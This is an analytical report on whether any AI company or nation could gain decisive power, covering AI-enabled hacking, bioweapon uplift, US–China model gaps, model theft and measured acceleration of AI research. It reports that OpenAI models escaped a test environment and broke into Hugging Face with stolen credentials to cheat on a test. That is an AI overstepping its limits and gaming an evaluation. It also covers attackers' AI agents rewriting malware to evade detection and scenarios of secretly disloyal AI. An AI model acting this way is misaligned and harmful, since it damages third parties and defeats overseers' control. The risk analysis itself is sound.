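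The first confirmed break-ins were on decoy servers. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that a researcher at Perplexity, an AI company, recorded 35 break-ins on servers he had deliberately made easy to attack. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, withdrew its statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. Another firm, Trail of Bits, said it had a method that worked against standard servers, but had not published it.

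On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls. They had attacked targets in four countries and entered a network linked to the US government. That is serious espionage, but nobody had reported the feared mass attacks by the end of October. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

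The outcome is reassuring about how well defenders can respond when they get a warning and a fix, but it doesn't show what would happen if an attacker found flaws like these first and kept them secret.

### Who has used AI to attack?

There is plenty of evidence that models help human attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, many connected to Ukraine. Whenever security software recognised the group's malware, the group's AI agents rewrote it until it escaped detection. In another, criminals broke into a software provider and, in about 34 hours, took login credentials belonging to more than 40 companies. AI agents did nearly all of that work.

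Anthropic says individuals can now run hacking campaigns that needed many skilled people a year earlier. In the cases it describes, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI agents had stolen, and the harm was mainly espionage, theft and extortion. None of the hackers used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. But Anthropic can only describe the misuse it caught, and attackers can also use other companies' models.

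An AI developer could do considerably more damage than its customers. It can run its best model without safeguards and with far more computing power than most criminals could afford. It may also know of software flaws that nobody has fixed. Anthropic knew of serious weaknesses in every major operating system for weeks before it told the software's makers. A company in that position might have the most powerful collection of cyberweapons in the world if it chose to use such flaws in an attack. There is no public evidence that any frontier developer has launched such an attack, and a developer's own staff and government would have strong reasons to stop it.

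The incidents during Anthropic's and AISI's tests show that a model acting on its own initiative can attack someone its user never meant to target, but they don't show that it would try to cause a catastrophe.

### How much help do models give with biological weapons?

More than 100 experts wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026 under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. They reported that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This does not show that the models could provide such help, but the companies took the possibility seriously enough to restrict products they wanted to sell.

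Anthropic distinguishes help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with new ones. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's assessments, says the company thought Mythos Preview could probably give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. The model could save even experts a lot of time. Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophe from this as "very low but not negligible", partly because of its safeguards.

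Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* that Fable 5, a later model, can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Fable therefore passes sensitive biology questions to a weaker model, which also makes Fable unsuitable for professional biological research. Anthropic doesn't think its models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon.

That last judgement depends on a definition that Anthropic has changed. Anthropic used to ask whether a model could "significantly help" people trying to make new weapons, and now asks whether it could "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring others. For example, a skilled team might need only a little help, which a model could give without replacing anyone.

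The radio station WDBO reported that some of the misuse Anthropic found in 2026 involved research that could have led to biological weapons, including a request for help making a virus more harmful. These attempts show that some people want this help, but they don't show that a model has brought anyone close to a working weapon.

There is no comparable evidence that a developer would use its model to make such a weapon, or that a model would try to make one itself. Either would still need someone to do the laboratory work.

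### Eleven months without filters

Safeguards reduce the risk only if they are on. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had not covered the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even a relatively unskilled attacker.

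The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records that normally alert reviewers. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed on the platforms, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

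Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased the real danger. That seems plausible, since most of the conversations were short and few contractors probably wanted a weapon. But in February, while the gap was still open, the company rated the risk from its models "very low" without considering these platforms. It has since raised the rating to "low", and says the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist.

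Some contractors also obtained unauthorised access to Anthropic's models through a separate flaw. For about two weeks, their access included Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most restricted model, without its biological filters. Nobody stole the model itself, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

### How long does exclusive access last?

If only one company has a dangerous model, it has an advantage over everyone else, but others may soon build one. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April and added about 150 in June. In October, it opened a programme that let any qualifying security professional apply to use its most capable models with fewer restrictions.

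Two later events suggest that Anthropic had a clear lead in hacking for months rather than years. On 21 July, fifteen weeks after the April announcement, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, as Anthropic noted in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By October, researchers were using models from OpenAI and Google to find critical flaws in PHP. Neither event proves that a rival had matched Mythos Preview on every task.

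Once an open-weight model can hack as well as Mythos Preview could in April, access limits will no longer help, because users can remove the model's safeguards. Open-weight models are generally some months behind the leading models, so defenders will have had only those months to prepare.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 secret software flaws and ways of exploiting them. They estimated that these stayed usable for almost seven years on average, and that outsiders independently discovered only about 6% of the flaws within a year. If several companies' AI models search the same software, a secret collection of flaws will probably lose its value much faster.

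But even a lead of a few months could be enough for one major attack. A brief lead is therefore more useful for causing a catastrophe than for ruling afterwards, which would require a lasting advantage. A developer with a new, unreleased model may also regain exclusive access each time others catch up with its previous one.

### The distance to ten million deaths

The cyberattacks of 2026 came nowhere near the threshold of ten million deaths, and neither did earlier ones. In 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread through companies around the world. It did about $10 billion of damage, by an American government estimate, but did not cause mass casualties. For comparison, a winter storm in February 2021 cut off power to more than four million homes and businesses in Texas, some of them for days. State officials counted 246 deaths from the storm and its effects,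 and the threshold is about 40,000 times that number.

To kill that many people directly, an attacker would probably have to cut off electricity, water and food across much of a continent for weeks or months, despite continuous efforts to restore them. No public test shows that a model can do this. Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its main catastrophic scenarios because it doesn't consider them catastrophic enough on their own, though Mowshowitz thinks that is a mistake. A cyberattack could also kill millions indirectly if a nuclear power mistook it for the start of a war.

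Biological weapons could in principle reach the threshold more easily. The World Health Organization estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, so a single outbreak can exceed the threshold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in early 2026 of an attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more", as quoted in SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing*.

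Making such an attack work is difficult. Before its nerve gas attack in Tokyo, Aum Shinrikyo tried biological weapons. It had plenty of money and trained scientists, but those attempts are not known to have killed anyone. AI models may now supply some of the knowledge the cult lacked. Public evidence does not show whether this knowledge is enough to overcome the practical obstacles, and nobody can safely test the whole process.

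So there is no good evidence from either field that an AI system or company can kill ten million people today. That conclusion is fairly secure for cyberattacks alone, but much less secure for biological weapons, where the greatest concern is a group of people with a model's help. If such a group did gain a major strategic advantage from AI, the advantage would belong to the group rather than to the model or its developer.

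Sotala's definition also requires only a risk of catastrophe, and the companies' ratings are hard to compare with it because, as Mowshowitz points out, "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. If an attack that would kill ten million people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, a company might reasonably call the risk low, but it would amount to an average of 10,000 deaths a year.

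## Does any company or country hold a decisive lead?

As far as public evidence shows, no company or country is far enough ahead in AI to take control of the world. In late 2026 the three leading American developers are probably within a few months of one another, and the best Chinese model that anyone can download is about three months behind the best American ones. A three-month lead might be long enough for a surprise attack, but at the present pace of AI progress it is too short to impose rule on unwilling rivals.

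### The gaps between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Artificial Analysis combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. Willison (2026) gave the leading scores as of 23 October in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 55 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 |
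| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 53 |

Release dates show roughly how long rivals took to match Fable 5.1's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) dates Fable 5.1's release to 1 September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same month and Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary by She Zongming (佘, 2026). So OpenAI took less than a month, and Google took between one and two. By then Anthropic had released Opus 5.5. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November, and on 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model on the Progress Index, a separate measure that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time.

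These dates cover only products on sale. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* that in July OpenAI was already testing a model "even more capable" than the one it had just released. Anthropic's staff were using the unreleased Model 2 by August.

If companies hold models back for different lengths of time, release dates can understate a company's lead or show the wrong company ahead. Suppose one company releases a model in March that it finished in February, and a rival releases an equally good one in May that it finished in January. The first company looks two months ahead but is really a month behind. If the first company had instead finished its model in November and the rival had finished in April, the first company would really be five months ahead. But to be years ahead at the present pace, a company would have to be hiding far more than one unreleased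 model.

No company seems close to a decisive advantage over the others. By Pimpale's test, a company would have one only if it could stop its rivals from developing better AI. In 2026, Anthropic came closest to a clear lead, in hacking, but within fifteen weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's servers. One company could still win most of the market, but that would not give it the power to shut down its rivals' research.

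### Why close competition restrains companies

The AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks that this closeness protects everyone else, and that it may not last. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026), she starts from the idea that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use AI to fix flaws that AI has found. Auditors may need it to catch fraud when there is too much for any human team to check, and armies may need it to defend against other armies' AI.

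Cotra says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable. As long as several companies have models of similar ability, a government that distrusts one company's AI can use another's to check it.

She expects the danger to come when AI systems match people at AI research. If progress then becomes very fast, a lead of the same few months could mean a vast difference in ability, and the leader's AI might be too strong for any rival's AI to check. She writes that "we might be forced to rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude."

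The leading company could then gain power in two ways. It could sell its AI to the police and the armed forces until they could not work without it. If the company had trained the AI to be loyal to its chief executive, they would be relying on systems that only appeared to serve the government. Alternatively, the company could keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

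The first way seems more plausible. Weapons need factories and testing, which take time and are hard to hide from a government. A company that sells disloyal AI needs only customers, and the government itself would install the AI.

Cotra considers keeping several companies level with each other, but she points out that a tighter race leaves them less time to make their systems safe. Keeping them level would also be hard to arrange. She is more interested in rules requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would have to verify compliance with both rules.

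The first rule would have forced Anthropic to put Mythos Preview on general sale in April, before software makers had fixed the flaws it could exploit. A regulator could allow a delay, but the company would then have exclusive use of the model during the delay, which the rule is meant to prevent. The second rule avoids this conflict, but it requires inspectors to tell whom a model is really loyal to, and nobody can yet do that reliably.

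A reader who posts as Linch thought the government was much more likely to partly or fully nationalise the AI companies. The executive branch might then decide which goals the models have and who can use them. Nationalisation would stop a company from overpowering the state, but it could leave a few officials with the same power.

### How likely is it that a few people end up in control?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the estimate in its newsletter on 26 November.

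The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so it is not an overall forecast. Someone who sees an even chance that both assumptions hold would halve it, to 11 or 12 percent for these routes. They would also have to consider separately what happens if nobody can control the AI.

The method relies largely on judgement. The author combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates, though more detailed ones. The ranges around the figures are wide, and a careful person with different instincts could easily arrive at 10% or 40%.

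The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total. Routes involving heads of government make up more than half of it. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting alone account for only about 8 of the 23 points, mainly because their own government would probably notice their growing power and could stop them.

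Governments certainly have the means to act, but they may not see the danger in time. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal points out that the leading developers understand their technology better than regulators do, so a dramatic breakthrough could catch a government unprepared. If a company could keep such a breakthrough secret for several months during very fast progress, 8 points might be too low. An alliance between a company and a democratic leader could also make the government a less reliable check.

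### What companies depend on

AI companies have far more money than most past technology projects had. According to Segal, the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024. He also quotes OpenAI researchers who thought it plausible that private spending on advanced AI exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country.

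But companies are still small compared with large states. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP, while the largest national economy accounts for about a quarter of it. Developers also raise much of their money from investors who want a return, and those investors could stop funding a company long before it was strong enough to ignore them.

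The company also can't make its own chips. Google and Amazon design some of theirs, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. All these companies still rely on the same few suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. A government that wanted to stop a company could block deliveries of new chips, though the chips already in its data centres would keep working.

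Cutting off electricity would work faster, since a large data centre is easy to find and cannot move. The company also holds its buildings, bank accounts and patents under the law of the country it operates in.

Governments also depend on AI companies. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk during their dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the American military was using Claude to support operations in Iran. The government could punish the company while using its product in a war, but the episode also suggests how quickly a state can come to rely on a supplier it does not trust.

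Weaker states are more exposed to pressure from technology companies. Segal warns that these companies could cut such states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over tax or regulation. That would be a serious threat to a country whose hospitals and banks ran on one company's AI. The company would have leverage over particular decisions, but no soldiers or courts with which to govern.

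No company has a decisive advantage over its own state or any other major power. A company's best way to gain one would be to make itself indispensable to a government, and this has already begun on a small scale.

### The United States and China compared

According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), American leaders are betting that the most capable models will bring a strategic advantage that rivals can't overcome, while Chinese leaders are betting more on widespread use, low-cost models and AI built into physical machines.

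| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The best public models | The best open-weight model, about three months behind |
| Computing power | About 75% of the world's total in May 2025 | About 15% |
| Energy | A growing constraint on data centres | Abundant, cheap and expanding |
| Manufacturing | Strong in chip design and satellites, dependent on imports | Much larger industrial base and control of critical minerals |
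| Money | Far more private capital | Heavy state support but less capital |
| Deployment | Concentrated on the most capable systems | A national push to use AI throughout the economy |

The figures for computing power come from Segal and measure clusters of graphics chips, which developers use to train and run AI. They are a year and a half old, and the American advantage may have grown since then. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis of the plans of the two main chip designers, Nvidia and China's Huawei, which projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. American export controls prevent China from buying the best chips and the machines that make them.

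China has the advantage in electricity, generating more than twice as much as the United States. JPMorganChase finds that this gap is widening and thinks it limits how far the United States can use its lead in hardware. Chips can't be used for training until they have power. For now, China's shortage of chips is probably a bigger constraint than the United States' shortage of power, but China is better placed to expand once it has the chips.

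Manufacturing matters even more for domination, because drones, missiles and interceptors are made in factories, and China could build many of these weapons faster than the United States, although the United States launches far more satellites. China's control of critical minerals also gives it a way to retaliate without fighting, and JPMorganChase says this has already made Washington reluctant to press China harder.

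The evidence on deployment is mixed. JPMorganChase sees Chinese open-weight models winning market share around the world, while Anthropic says businesses adopt them less than the leading closed models. Both could be true, since a low price matters more to some customers than to others. The American and Chinese armed forces already use AI. Anthropic says China has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

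JPMorganChase concludes that the United States has a meaningful overall lead, but one narrower and more fragile than most people think. The bank's scorecard is a set of qualitative judgements, but it is hard to see how any reasonable weighting of such mixed strengths would show a decisive advantage for either country.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Raschka measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on the Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi on 23 October, 52 days later, and published the weights on 4 November, when the lag was 64 days. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows by a day for each day the open-weight model stays the same.

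The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. So China leads the United States by about three months in models that anyone can download.

Progress comes in jumps, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the date. According to She Zongming, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the best closed one on Artificial Analysis's main index until Kimi K3.1 Pro cut the gap to 3. Six weeks later, Kimi was again 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The new American models released in November probably explain the change, though the index's tests also differ between versions.

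The measured lag depends just as much on the choice of test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis's main index and finds that the lag fell from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. Other tests give longer lags for the same models.

| Chinese model | Lag on the main index | Lag on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months | 5 to 9 months |
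| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | 4 to 7 months (hacking) |

The longer figures for DeepSeek come from a reader's calculation in the discussion of *How far behind are open models*, which the post's author thought sounded right. The range depends on which American model one treats as DeepSeek's equal. The hacking figure comes from *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, which cites estimates by AISI and a testing company, Irregular. Epoch AI warns that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol improved so suddenly at hacking that the old lag may not reliably predict when open-weight models will match them. On its own general index, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

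Such differences may arise partly because developers train their models to do well on popular public tests. A model can then match a rival's score on those tests but do worse on unfamiliar work. If so, three months underestimates China's real lag.

But a Chinese company's best model may not be open-weight. Anthropic says Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models closed, and some may have stronger ones that they have not released at all. American companies have unreleased models too, as Raschka notes. The gap between the countries is plausibly three to nine months, with the lower half of that range more likely for general ability and the upper half for hacking.

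The gap could also widen again. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests closed developers may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A company that publishes its weights sees less of what people do with them and earns less to spend on the next model.

### Could policy secure a two-year lead?

Anthropic argued in its May paper that it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" for the United States and its allies by 2028, rather than a lead of a few months. Governments would have to stop Chinese companies from accessing smuggled and offshore American chips and from using American models' outputs to copy them. One study that Anthropic cites estimates that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry.

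The argument depends on more computing power leading to better algorithms as well as bigger models. A company with more chips can run more experiments to find those algorithms. As AI does more of the research, the company can also use extra chips to run more AI researchers.

Anthropic has an interest in this because its models compete with cheaper Chinese ones and it buys large quantities of the chips that Chinese companies also want. Companies that oppose export restrictions have interests too. JPMorganChase notes that leading AI firms have told Washington the restrictions reduce the revenue they need to stay ahead. Neither group is neutral, but Anthropic's figure deserves particular caution because the paper presents it as a possibility and does not calculate it.

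The record so far partly supports both sides. The United States had about five times China's computing power in 2025 but stayed only months ahead, so more chips have not produced a proportionally longer lead. Anthropic would attribute this to the loopholes, and Chinese executives have themselves named the chip shortage as a main constraint.

She Zongming answers that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved after American companies had strengthened their defences against copying, and that copying can help a company catch up but not take the lead. Moonshot attributes the gains of the previous version, Kimi K3, to its own changes in how the model works. The release of K3.1 Pro weakens the claim that Chinese progress would stop without copying, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Moonshot could have used material it had copied earlier, and the new defences may not have stopped all copying.

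Anthropic describes large benefits if the United States gets a two-year lead. New abilities would reach China only in 2029 or 2030, and American AI would run much of the world economy. But the company rejects the idea of a finish line at which one side wins for good, and it says China could make up for weaker models by using them faster and more widely. The paper doesn't explain how the lead would make China obey, an explanation CSET would call a theory of victory. Its main military claim is that the lead would deter aggression.

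That is a weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of one to three years could be decisive. Segal thinks superintelligence would transform the strategic landscape, but he does not assume it will be built. If AI improves steadily without reaching that level, a two-year lead would be a valuable but ordinary advantage, like having better aircraft. If progress speeds up enough, the same lead could matter far more, and the United States would have much longer than it has now to turn better AI into weapons.

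### How leads leak

American companies lose part of their lead because Chinese companies still get access to advanced chips. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. The export rules cover the sale of chips but not their remote use, so Chinese companies can also rent them abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

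Outsiders often can't tell how much a model owes to these routes. In the same month, Anthropic cited reports that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on banned American chips, and JPMorganChase cited reports that DeepSeek had trained its V4 model on Huawei chips. If the Huawei reports are right, China's own chips are already good enough to train a model close to the frontier. Both accounts could be partly true, since a developer can use different chips for different stages of training.

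In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. It needs no access to the chips or the weights. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. The method works only on models that outsiders can use, so the copy always comes after the original, but the commercial pressure to sell AI also keeps rivals close. A company that kept its best model internal would completely prevent this copying, which is one reason Cotra's worry about secret models is serious.

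Published research spreads more openly, and it flows both ways. When Moonshot publishes a model's weights, American engineers can study them as well.

Theft could close a gap much faster. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours. A company can make this much harder by limiting how fast data leaves its systems. At one megabit per second, the same transfer would take about three months. These limits don't protect ideas, which an employee can remember.

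In the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner argued that American AI companies measured their security against "random tech startups" and could barely keep out amateurs. The New York Times reported that year that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and taken details of its technology, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. Companies have much stronger reasons to protect themselves now, but Anthropic's trouble with contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview suggests that some of the old weaknesses remain.

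Attackers also have better tools. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. O'Brien reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into its servers in search of secret information that would help them cheat on a test. No spy was involved and no leading model was stolen, but a state could use an AI agent in much the same way to steal one.

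Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it the week before OpenAI admitted responsibility. A frontier developer should be harder to break into than Hugging Face, so the incident is modest evidence about the danger to OpenAI or Anthropic. It is better evidence that passwords and keeping flaws secret no longer offer much protection by themselves.

China has enough chips to run many copies of a stolen model, though far fewer than the United States could run. Each copy would be just as capable, but having fewer of them could matter a great deal if AI progress were very fast, because fewer copies can do less research.

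### Could either country dominate the other?

Given all these leaks, the United States would struggle to keep even a one-year lead without much tighter security, and its current lead is shorter than that. It could not use this lead to disarm China's nuclear forces, because that would require years of building weapons and sensors. China is in a weaker position because it has worse models and much less computing power. Neither country has a decisive advantage over the other. The United States could defeat many smaller countries in a war, but it could already do so long before modern AI.

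The main reason for doubt is that someone could have a secret lead. JPMorganChase points out that neither governments nor companies have much incentive to reveal their progress or their difficulties, so outsiders often learn the true position only when a new model appears. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 showed that China was much closer to the United States than many Americans had assumed. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a surprise in the other direction, and one Chinese analyst complained that the American side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun".

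Both surprises changed estimates of the gap by months. Another surprise of that size would not make either country dominant at the current pace. A hidden lead of several years might, but to build one a country would need large data centres and would have to keep thousands of employees quiet.

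## How quickly could the answer change?

At the present pace of AI progress, a lead of a few months doesn't give anyone control of the world. Such a lead could become much more dangerous if AI systems sped up AI research enough, and that speed-up seems to have begun. The best outside estimate is that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Progress would have to be far faster than that for such a short lead to become decisive, but the pace may keep rising.

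### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined company data on test scores, computing power, staffing and use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mainly to analyse the data.

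METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it expected. That access included scores for unreleased Anthropic models. METR did not ask to try those models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's figures.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

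| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without its latest internal models | 1.7 times |

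The 95% interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Much of the wider range comes from different assumptions about how hard the tests are, and Brinsa reports that METR found most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. At the bottom of that range, Anthropic would hardly have sped up. The index alone therefore can't establish that progress has doubled, and METR also relied on evidence it could not publish. Most, but not all, of the team agreed that progress had doubled.

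The unreleased models make it more likely that the increase in the pace of progress is lasting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump with Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. The later internal models don't fit that pattern. But Anthropic's progress was fairly slow for a stretch before late 2025, which could make the increase look bigger than it was.

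AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's conclusion covered only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Real work is often vaguer, and progress on it may be slower.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the speed-up. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. This estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

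Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove details "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR's estimate is still better evidence than a company's description of itself, but outside readers cannot test the strongest part of the case for it.

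### The early-warning threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds at which more capable models require the company to do more about safety. One threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when its overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and the speedup could plausibly come from automated research rather than more computing power.

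In a separate review on 5 November, METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed this threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Both can be true because the threshold measures the pace of research, not what a particular model might do. A company can double its pace of research while people still choose the experiments and check the results.

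Anthropic was more cautious in public. In August it said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". By early November, it said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought the published evidence showed that Anthropic had already met it.

The August statement and METR's estimate use different baselines. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic was comparing its research speed with what it would have been without AI. METR compared the company's progress with its past progress. Suppose hiring and new training methods would have made progress 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI, and it is actually twice as fast. AI has then multiplied the pace by only about 1.7. METR's estimate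 was also for October, by which time Anthropic had newer models.

But the different definitions do not fully excuse the August wording. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a note that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used figures in that version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

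Anthropic's earlier evidence was even weaker. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The staff survey was small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it alone. METR then found such a speed-up in the autumn.

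### Faster staff and faster progress

In informal polls where they voted with emoji, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, it would not mean that the models were improving 12 times faster.

Part of the difference is that AI helps more with some tasks than with others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. Tom's Hardware describes another Anthropic test, which measures how much models can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. If writing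 code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the researcher becomes only about 1.8 times as productive overall.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a stricter measure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Under this measure, AI makes employees four times as productive if Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI help and have every employee do four hours of work in one. Redwood thought it very unlikely that the AI systems of the time provided a gain that large.

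Cotra works in the other direction, from METR's doubling to how much faster the staff must be. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently its developer uses that power. Suppose that in an ordinary year, extra computing power contributes two doublings and better methods another two. To get eight doublings a year instead of four without buying chips any faster, the developer needs six from better methods, three times as many as before. If better methods normally contributed twice as much as computing power, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

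Finding better methods takes both people's work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, so that

research pace ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same computing power, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she thinks the staff may now be about ten times as fast. She means that each researcher does ten days of work in a day. This is more useful than ten times as many researchers, who would have to coordinate.

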